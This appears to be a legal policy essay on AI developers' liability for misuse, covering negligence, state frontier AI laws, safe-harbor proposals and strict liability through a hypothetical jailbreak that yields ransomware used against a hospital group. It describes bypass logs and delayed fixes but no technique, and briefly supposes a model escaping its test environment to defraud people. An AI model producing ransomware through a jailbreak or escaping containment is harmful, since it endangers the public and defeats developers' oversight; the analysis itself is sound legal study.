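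In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working set, and most tug companies did not supply one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owner liable anyway, since a radio cost little and could have saved the barges. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. People usually cite the case to show that an entire industry can be careless, but Hand also noted that one line did equip its tugs and that there was no settled custom either way.

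*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. If courts ask what is reasonable, not just what is common, they can hold a respected voluntary standard against a company that ignores it. The paper's main example is NIST's guidance on generative AI, which suggests that companies have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Leading developers also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a place to develop shared standards. The paper concludes that a company without a plan to halt such a system breaches its duty of care and would be liable for any damage that follows.

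Their premise is sound, but their conclusion goes too far. A jury may treat NIST's guidance as evidence of what careful companies do, but it doesn't have to. NIST also leaves companies free to use the framework as "best suits their needs". The hospital group would also have to prove causation. If a developer with a plan to halt its model would still have kept it running on day 3, the lack of a plan did not cause the harm.

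Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that compliance with a useful standard could be persuasive evidence of care but not automatic proof. Choi adds that developers cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but the law does not expect them to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. On this account, a developer need not adopt a filter that one laboratory has described in a paper, but would have to explain why it lacks the filter once several competitors use it in public products.

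The weak point of this approach is that AI has few settled standards. Choi observes that reasonableness works well as a test when people broadly agree on good practice, but that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed to produce agreement. NIST's framework notes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. Two juries could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same 97% detection rate and three-week delay, and it would be hard to say which was wrong.

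Choi suggests judging AI developers by customary care, as courts judge doctors and lawyers. A doctor is liable only for departing from established practice, and following a respectable minority school is enough to avoid liability. Expert witnesses would have to testify about the AI industry's practices, and developers would still be liable for plainly unacceptable conduct. This would make verdicts more predictable, but it would give up most of what *The T.J. Hooper* achieved. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and if all of them left confirmed bypasses open for three weeks, that delay would become the custom. Choi sees the field's small size as a reason to hope for common standards, but those standards could be lax.

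Ramakrishnan, by contrast, raises the possibility that a legislature could impose penalties or extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used. It could also make the developer's directors personally liable. The benchmark would then be the best practice in the field, so the one tug line with radios would have been enough to show that the others fell short.

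### What developers must already write down

Obeying a safety statute counts much as following custom does. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless, because legislatures usually set minimums and write them for ordinary conditions. The Third Restatement therefore treats compliance as evidence of care but lets a jury find that the defendant should have done more.

Breaking a statute has a stronger effect. Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can establish breach by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In New York, violating a state statute can settle the question of breach, while California and Illinois let the defendant rebut the inference.

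Three states now have statutes on the safety records of frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for the three state laws.

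| Rules | Start date | Main records | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Published safety framework; report on each new model | 15 days | Creates none; leaves negligence suits alone |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Creates none; leaves negligence suits alone |
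| Illinois act | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | Creates none; leaves negligence suits alone |
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties began August 2, 2025 | Safety framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Creates none; leaves national law alone |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. In Illinois, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it responds to safety incidents. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments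 and their results. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. New York has a similar rule, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*.

These documents are much less detailed than the records a jury would need. The Illinois act's reporting rules call for summaries and do not mention red-team transcripts, miss rates by language or a dated log of jailbreaks. A developer could publish everything the rules require and still have no evidence of how quickly it fixed the bypass in the hospital case, so the most useful evidence is still the records engineers keep for their own purposes.

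The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two states. From 2028, an outside auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must describe and explain any material departure from the act's requirements. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and keeps the full copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore learn of a departure before filing suit. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework was strict enough.

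None of the three laws lets an injured person sue for a violation. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The three laws also don't take away a negligence claim that someone already has. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers from some claims. The Illinois act exempts incident reports and unredacted audits from public-records requests to the state, but that exemption does not authorize a developer to withhold its own copies in discovery.

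In Europe, the documents mostly go to officials. Kierans and colleagues note that the AI Act gives the AI Office access to a developer's internal documentation, while a proposed AI Liability Directive would have let plaintiffs obtain documentation about high-risk systems. The European Commission abandoned that directive in 2025. An injured person in Germany or France still has to rely on national law or the revised Product Liability Directive.

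The state laws also have little to do with most misuse. They concern "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type. A cyberattack is on the list only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The ransomware attack on the hospital group falls outside this definition both because it cost only $40 million and because a person ran it. A jury would learn little about the developer's defenses against ransomware from its compliance with these laws, and a violation would probably not give the hospital group a claim of negligence per se. A plaintiff might get more use out of a legislative finding in California's SB 53, quoted by Ramakrishnan, that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding suggests that the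 legislature expected more from developers than paperwork, although it doesn't create an enforceable duty.

### When a developer breaks its own safety framework

DLA Piper (2026) explains that all three states require a covered developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The state can penalize a developer for breaking rules the developer wrote itself.

Without such a statute, courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. Treating them as the standard would leave a company that aimed higher than the law requires worse off than one that wrote nothing down. The new statutes may change this for catastrophic harms. If a developer skips a test that its framework promises and a catastrophe follows, the victims can argue that it broke a safety statute and that this establishes breach. The developer will answer that the legislature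 left enforcement to the Attorney General and did not intend private plaintiffs to enforce the statute indirectly. I expect courts to disagree about that argument.

A framework can also be evidence, in smaller cases, of what the developer thought possible. Suppose the hospital developer had publicly promised, as Anthropic has, to start on preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a severe jailbreak, and the promise covered this bypass. Its log shows that staff confirmed the bypass on day 3 and put nothing in place until day 24. The developer would have difficulty arguing to the jury that interim measures were impractical, because it had publicly promised to use them.

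A promise to "respond promptly" would be much less useful to the hospital group, so developers have a reason to write vaguely. An Illinois act limits this a little. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But neither rule requires a developer to commit to a specific number of days.

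### The hospital case under negligence

The hospital group's claim may be dismissed before any jury sees the records, because negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, although data breach cases have become an exception. A patient injured because the ransomware shut down an intensive care unit would not have this problem. This example assumes that the judge lets the hospital group's claim go ahead.

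The day 0 report of the bypass, together with any earlier red-team findings, is relevant to foreseeability because it shows that the developer knew people could get ransomware out of the model. From day 3, the developer also knew that this particular method worked.

Gaps in the developer's testing can bear on breach. The developer tested 1,000 prompts, all in English. If the attacker wrote in German, the hospital group can argue that testing in German was an easy precaution the developer skipped. The gap is irrelevant to this case if the attacker wrote in English.

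The dates in the log show how quickly the developer responded. Three days to confirm a report may be quick or slow depending on how many other reports were waiting, and three more weeks to fix the problem may be reasonable if the developer had to retrain a classifier. The developer still needs to explain why it did nothing in the meantime.

Under the Hand formula and the earlier figures, reasonable care required the developer to add the $2 million stopgap filter if it would have cut the chance of this $40 million loss by more than 5 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the developer could foresee several such attacks, because the formula counts harm to everyone the filter would protect. The two sides may agree fairly closely on the cost of the filter and the size of the loss, which leaves them to dispute P and what the records show about it.

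Suppose a search of the traffic on day 3 would have found eight accounts using the bypass to ask for ransomware. If each had a 1% chance of carrying out an attack on this scale before the fix, the chance of at least one attack was

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7%.

A filter that stopped 80% of such attacks would have cut the risk by about 6.2 points, so reasonable care required the developer to include it. If each account had only a 0.5% chance, the filter would have cut the risk by about 3.1 points, and leaving it out was reasonable. The verdict therefore depends on whether the chance per account was 0.5% or twice that, which nobody measured. Since the hospital group has to prove its case, a jury that can't choose between the two figures should find for the developer.

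The hospital group may do better by arguing about the search itself. If searching the traffic and banning those eight accounts would have cost $20,000, the developer owed that much as long as it would have cut the chance of the loss by more than

$20,000 / $40 million = 0.05 percentage points.

The search easily passes even on the lower estimate of risk, provided that some of the banned users would not have opened new accounts. The search is also a reply to a developer that says the records contain no evidence of a high P, because the developer could have looked for it.

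Hindsight is a serious problem for any argument about P. Jurors know the attack happened, which makes it seem more likely than it did on day 3. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and asked others to judge the city's decision after a flood had happened. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of the second group thought leaving it out was negligent, and instructions meant to counter hindsight made no significant difference.

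Dated records help a court because they show what staff believed before anyone knew the outcome. But they can also worsen hindsight bias. A single warning looks obvious when lawyers present it without the 300 other open reports in the same log. The jury should also see those reports and how serious each one looked at the time.

Jurors may also have trouble understanding the evidence. They can follow the dates in a jailbreak log without technical training, but they will need experts to explain a classifier test, and Ramakrishnan doubts that plaintiffs can easily find them. Many people at the leading independent testing organizations used to work for AI developers, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still hold shares in those companies. The organizations also depend on the developers for access to their models. A hospital group could obtain all the documents it requests and still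 struggle to find someone able and willing to explain them.

Judges can protect developers from some jury mistakes. Ramakrishnan suggests that they may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Early dismissals would reduce the pressure on developers to make their models refuse useful requests. But in many cases nobody would weigh the records, which would remove much of the negligence approach's appeal.

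### Reaching a jury without further proof of carelessness

Ramakrishnan thinks that for some failures, such as a chatbot actively encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He calls this a behavioral malfunction doctrine. It extends *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

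He offers several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violated a clear public expectation of safety, or went against the developer's own specific intentions. In the milder version of the doctrine, the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses on breach unless it proves that it took reasonable care, so its defense would rest mainly on its test results and logs.

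The doctrine would help plaintiffs who can't find or afford experts. One objection is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate what the developer did. Ramakrishnan answers that evidence of serious wrongdoing can still raise damages, and that plaintiffs in early chatbot cases have made detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

It is much less clear that the doctrine should cover jailbreaks. A programmer who knowingly writes ransomware for a criminal commits a crime, but one who falls for a convincing cover story may not. A test based on the developer's intentions would reach too far, because every successful jailbreak makes a model do something its developer meant it to refuse. Expert testers have found jailbreaks even in carefully defended systems, as Cunningham and colleagues reported of Anthropic's classifiers. One successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of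 carelessness, and the hospital group would probably still need the log. A chatbot that urges a teenager toward suicide without being tricked is much stronger evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan's own examples mostly involve no trickery, and he suggests that courts might keep a high bar for claims about information with both good and bad uses.

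## The view that good records should earn legal protection

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer in the hospital case finds out whether its safeguards were good enough only when a jury decides, perhaps years after the attack. Supporters of safe harbors think a developer should be able to find out beforehand. A safe harbor protects defendants who meet stated conditions from some or all liability. In proposals for AI, the conditions usually concern testing, publishing and keeping records.

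Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, argues that lawsuits set the standard of care too late and leave the decision to people without expertise. A juror may have to decide which tests a company should have run ten years earlier. By then the field will have changed so much that other companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date, and wants companies to have clear and affordable ways to meet them. It does not want a broad exemption from liability, because AI will be too common for that and injured people need to be able to go to court.

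Experts who write a standard before an accident aren't influenced by the hindsight that Kamin and Rachlinski found hard to remove from people's judgments. A standard can also settle a point that a jury would otherwise have to guess at. If it gives developers three days to restrict a confirmed bypass, the hospital developer's staff know on day 3 that they have to restrict it by day 6, and nobody has to estimate P. But the experts can't know which bypass will turn up, so their standard has to cover how a developer responds to bypasses in general.

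Supporters also expect a safe harbor to encourage testing and disclosure. If a report of a working jailbreak counts toward legal protection, and not just as evidence of what the company knew, the company's lawyers have a reason to want engineers to write it.

### Dean Ball's proposal

The most detailed plan is in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote while he was a fellow at Fathom.

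A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry. Later bills call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO. Each IVO publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants protection chooses an IVO, meets its standards, and undergoes an annual audit. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that others cause by misusing its models.

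The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. (Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care.) The IVO can also withdraw the protection if the developer stops meeting the standards. The commission audits the IVOs periodically and can revoke the license of one that, for example, ignored a developer's violations.

The protection covers only misuse by others. People could still sue over a workplace accident, or under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. They could also sue if a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded them.

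Ball's main reason for treating misuse differently is that AI is a platform technology, like the telephone or electricity. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also argues that people can use intelligence for almost anything, so a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. In his thought experiment, humans are still basically apes when somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

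This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but negligence law doesn't require that. The seller would owe damages only if it had left out a precaution that was worth its cost. The telephone comparison is also weak for the hospital case, because the model helped write the ransomware and could have refused, while a phone company doesn't help a caller write a script.

Ball's practical objections are harder to answer. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. He also thinks any liability rule would amount to strict liability for models that anyone can download, since a developer can always guard a model better by keeping it on its own servers. He would rather not have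 judges and juries write the first real safety standards in whichever case happens to reach them, because one bad ruling could set American developers back in their competition with China. He says only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But his own plan would pay victims of misuse nothing unless the developer had lost its protection.

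Ball makes the scheme voluntary, so a developer will join only if protection is worth more than certification costs. Suppose a developer expects misuse suits to cost it $30 million a year, and certification would cost $20 million. Full protection would leave it $10 million better off, so it joins. Ball also considers a weaker version in which courts would merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and he thinks some companies might then stay out. If the presumption reduced this developer's legal costs by a third, it would save only $10 million, less than the cost of certification. The incentive to join also depends on how much liability developers face without certification. If judges were already dismissing most misuse suits for lack of a duty, and the developer expected suits to cost it only $5 million, it would not join even for full protection.

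A presumption may also protect the developer less than it appears to, because the hospital group already has to prove that the developer was careless. A presumption that disappears as soon as the group produces some evidence of carelessness would hardly change the case. The statute would have to require stronger proof than usual to make a real difference.

Ball wants certified developers to meet a higher standard of care than other companies. If the IVOs' standards are higher than negligence law requires, certified developers would win most suits anyway, and the safe harbor would mainly save them the cost and risk of trials. If the standards are lower, the safe harbor would protect companies that a jury would have been right to find careless. Its effect therefore depends on what the IVOs require and how well they check compliance.

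IVOs could also help developers learn from each other. Ball points out that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and that an outside body could pass the information between them. Developers could then learn about a bypass recorded in another company's log before anyone used it against them.

### Four measures that protect developers

California's SB 813, from 2025, resembles Ball's proposal. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a defense in suits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in a state senate committee that year.

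The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, relies on publication instead of certification. It covers AI that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve patients and clients. If a model's error harms a client, the developer would be immune as long as it had published the model's specifications and explained its known limitations and failures. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud would end the immunity.

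Publication makes sense as a condition there, because a doctor who reads that a model is unreliable on drug doses can check the dose. It makes much less sense for misuse, because the hospital group had no dealings with the model and no reason to read its documentation, and a criminal might read it carefully.

Illinois SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. These harms were events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, caused at least $1 billion in property damage, or involved the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The company said the approach would reduce serious risks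 while still letting people and businesses get the technology.

The shield is not in the frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July 2026, which leaves negligence claims alone.

The thresholds in SB 3444 are hard to defend. A careless developer could have been liable for an attack that did $900 million of damage, but not for one that did $1.1 billion. Ball suggests roughly the opposite for legislators who want a limit, with full protection below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage and only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection, above it. The Illinois approach would have shielded careless developers from liability for the harms that the public most needs them to prevent, though the best argument for it is that a single enormous verdict could bankrupt a developer.

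Texas has enacted a narrow defense. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, the state attorney general can seek penalties from companies that, for example, develop AI intended to encourage crime or self-harm. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through red-teaming, or if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar framework. This gives companies a direct reason to look for problems. But only the attorney general can bring these cases, and the defense does not apply to a negligence suit by someone injured with the help of a model.

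The table also includes the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is easy to mistake for a safe harbor.

| Measure | What the developer documents | Who checks | Protection | What forfeits it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Compliance with an IVO's standards | The IVO, yearly | No tort suits over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of certification | Published in 2025 |
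| California SB 813 | Compliance with a licensed body's standards | That body | Defense in injury and property suits | Loss of certification | Stalled in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act | Specifications, known limits and failures | A court, if someone sues | Immunity when professionals use the model for clients | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, late updates | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety and transparency reports | A court, if someone sues | No liability for "critical harms" | Intent or recklessness | Shield absent from the frontier AI law enacted in July 2026 |
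| Texas AI law | Red-team findings, or internal review under a recognized framework | The attorney general and the court | Defense against state penalties only | Failing to find the problem in an approved way | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, test results, response to recommended fixes | An IVO, at least every six months, for the largest developers | None for developers; near-total immunity for IVOs | Willful misconduct by the IVO | Introduced July 2026 |

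### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether a developer's safety work is adequate.

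The IVO would report on weaknesses and recommend fixes at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do about them, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report this within a week. These deadlines cover only reporting, and the bill leaves the deadlines for making fixes to regulations.

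By the bill's definition, safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a different test from the Hand formula. Take a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is

1% × $200 billion = $2 billion,

so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. Now suppose that one more safeguard would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. It would save $1 billion in expected losses, and the Hand formula plainly requires it. The bill's definition does not, because the model passes without it. Regulations could demand more, but an IVO's finding that safeguards were adequate in this sense would be weak evidence of reasonable care.

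The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity, defense or presumption. It also does not specify how courts should treat an IVO's report, so a jury would weigh the report like other evidence. The bill exempts the reports from public-records requests to the government, but developers and IVOs would have to keep full copies and the supporting materials for at least five years, and nothing in the bill protects those copies from discovery.

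The bill does protect the IVOs. If a model that an IVO had assessed were involved in a catastrophe, the victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They could not recover from an IVO that had carelessly approved a dangerous model. The IVO's main penalty would be losing its license, which it could avoid by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. This gives an IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of. Some of those warnings would be useful, but others would mainly protect the IVO, and plaintiffs would search the whole list for one that matched their injury.

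Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. This would probably displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. The section preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as ordinary negligence law. A developer might still argue that a verdict faulting it for not hiring outside testers amounts to a new state obligation, and the bill does not clearly settle that point.

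The hospital attack falls outside the bill because it doesn't meet the thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are the same as in the state laws. But the bill counts a model's help in making a cyber weapon even when a person carries out the attack, so a much larger ransomware attack could qualify.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

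### The Senate's duty of care

Senators have been discussing a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care under federal law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published a text.

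A duty of care in this bill might not help injured people. Under the duty described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would then show its safeguard records to an official before anything went wrong. The bill's text would determine whether an injured person could also sue over a failure to take those steps, and whether state negligence claims would be unaffected.

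The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers. The Commerce Committee's top Democrat released her own plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

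### ARI's objections and the lenient verifier

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for strict federal rules for AI developers but rejects giving those who follow them immunity, safe harbors or even presumptions in their favor. ARI argues that companies that stand to gain from weak oversight should not write their own rules, and says that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years.

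ARI's full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the government set minimum standards and examine every covered developer. Private verifiers might eventually do much of the checking that developers follow their safety frameworks, but the government would always judge whether those frameworks are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs do both.

ARI's plan would also remove an important reason for safe harbors, which is to persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme like Ball's. Developers couldn't refuse verification if the law required it, as ARI and the FRONTIER Act both propose. The remaining argument is that developers need predictable rules. ARI's plan would give them clear federal standards, but a jury could still find that reasonable care required more than the federal minimum.

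Ball and ARI both worry that developers would shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose one IVO's standards cost a developer $50 million a year to meet, while another's cost $10 million, and a certificate from either gives the same protection. The developer saves $40 million by choosing the lenient one. Ball's remedy is that if the government revokes an IVO's license, every developer it certified loses protection, including those whose models harmed nobody. If this would expose the developer to $200 million in claims, choosing the lenient IVO still pays unless the chance of revocation is above

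$40 million / $200 million = 20%.

Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the government to use it only for serious misconduct, which makes it less of a deterrent. A regulator might well be more hesitant still if several leading developers chose the same lenient IVO, because revoking its license would remove protection from much of the industry at once. The threat of revocation would also be weak if developers could move to another IVO and keep their protection for harms that had already happened.

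ARI would change who chooses and pays the verifier. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, no IVO could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In a mature market, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. A developer could still pick a lenient verifier, but would benefit little if the assigned one was strict.

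ARI also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about immunity for verifiers. ARI would accept some protection while the government is examining the same risks, partly to help a market develop. It wants that protection to shrink once the public depends on the verifiers' work, because an IVO that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, but its plan, unlike Ball's, would work without one.

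### The hospital case under two safe harbors

As written, none of the four measures above would decide the hospital group's claim. The group's $40 million loss is far below the threshold in SB 3444, the attacker was not a professional serving a client, the Texas defense applies only to penalties, and SB 813 did not pass. But a legislature could extend either approach to cover all misuse.

Under a publish-and-be-protected rule, a developer would escape liability for misuse if it had published its safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The hospital developer published its framework and its 97% test result, and disclosed that all 1,000 prompts were in English. It has met the condition, even if the attacker wrote in German.

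The hospital group would then have to prove recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a serious and unjustified risk and ignored it. The log shows that staff knew about the bypass from day 3. But if eight accounts were using it, each with a 0.5% to 1% chance of carrying out such an attack, the total chance was only about 4% to 8%. A jury could find that ignoring that risk for $2 million was careless but not reckless, so the hospital group would probably lose.

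A duty to publish new failures would not help either. Under a rule like the RISE Act's, the developer would have 30 days from confirming the bypass, so its deadline would be day 33, sixteen days after the attack. A shorter deadline might do harm, since publicly describing a bypass before fixing it would help other criminals find it.

A certification rule could produce a different result if it required timely fixes. Suppose the IVO's standard gives developers three days after confirming a severe bypass to take interim measures and 30 days to fix it. A developer that misses either deadline loses its protection for any harm done through that bypass. The hospital developer would have had to act by day 6 but did nothing until day 24, so it would have no protection against this claim.

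When a developer loses a safe harbor, the case only returns to ordinary negligence, so the hospital group still has to prove that the developer was careless and that an interim measure would have prevented the attack. But the developer's agreement to the three-day deadline would count against it, much as a broken public promise would.

If the standard had set only the 30-day deadline, the fix on day 24 would have met it and the developer would have kept its protection. The choice of deadlines therefore matters more to the hospital group than the 97% test result does.

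Under Ball's proposal, an IVO that discovered the missed deadline at its next yearly audit could withdraw the developer's certificate. But the certificate was valid on day 17, so unless the withdrawal applied to past harms, the hospital group would have to prove gross negligence. Its best argument would be that the developer didn't run a $20,000 search that could have found the eight accounts. Omitting such a cheap precaution is harder to excuse than omitting a $2 million filter.

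Deadlines also create new ways to cheat. Staff have a reason to confirm reports slowly if the three days run from confirmation, and to rate this bypass as moderate if the deadline applies only to severe ones. An IVO that reads only the finished log would miss both, so it would have to try a sample of reported bypasses itself and compare its own dates and ratings with the developer's.

The rule works best if the developer follows it. On day 6, the developer could spend $20,000 to search its traffic and ban the eight accounts, which would meet the interim deadline without spending $2 million on the stricter filter. If each account had a 1% chance of carrying out the attack, the expected loss before the search was about 7.7% × $40 million, or $3.1 million. If the bans prevented half of such attacks, they would reduce the expected loss by about $1.5 million. But if the attacker opened a new account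 and succeeded, the developer would keep its protection and the hospital group would bear the whole $40 million loss.

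## The view that developers should pay whatever their records say

In the last version of the hospital case, the developer met its deadline and kept its protection, and the hospital group bore a $40 million loss. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay, because it chose to release the model and earned money from it, while the hospital group had no say in either.

Law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. If a man's tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, he owes the neighbor compensation even if he took reasonable precautions. The law treats using dynamite and keeping tigers as abnormally dangerous because these activities are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece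 of AI Governance*, also rejects van der Merwe and colleagues' view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people.

Negligence law leaves part of that problem unsolved. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $30 million, and criminals using it would cause $50 million in expected damage even after the developer took every precaution worth its cost. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it releases the model. (A jury could in theory find the release itself careless, but courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth doing at all.) Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $20 million, so it waits until it has better safeguards.

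Ramakrishnan's objection, that developers are paid for only part of the good their models do, applies here too. If the model is worth another $40 million to its users beyond what they pay, the release leaves society $20 million better off, but strict liability would stop it. Strict liability therefore blocks some releases that should go ahead, and nobody knows whether this mistake would be more common than the one negligence makes in allowing some releases that should not.

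Another argument is that fault is hard for victims to prove. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that "victims can't prove what they can't see". Discovery lets plaintiffs see a good deal, but they have to know what to ask for and pay experts to explain what they receive. Under strict liability, they would not have to reconstruct what the company's staff knew or should have done.

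Strict liability could also change what developers spend money on. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of an attack that causes $40 million in damage and leads to a lawsuit. Under negligence, it would have an even chance of winning the suit. The developer could improve its records, which would raise its chance of winning to 70% but prevent no attacks, or it could buy a filter that cuts the yearly chance of an attack to 4%.

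| Purchase | Cost | Yearly saving under negligence | Yearly saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better records | $100,000 | 5% × 20% × $40 million = $400,000 | $0 |
| Filter | $300,000 | 1% × 50% × $40 million = $200,000 | 1% × $40 million = $400,000 |

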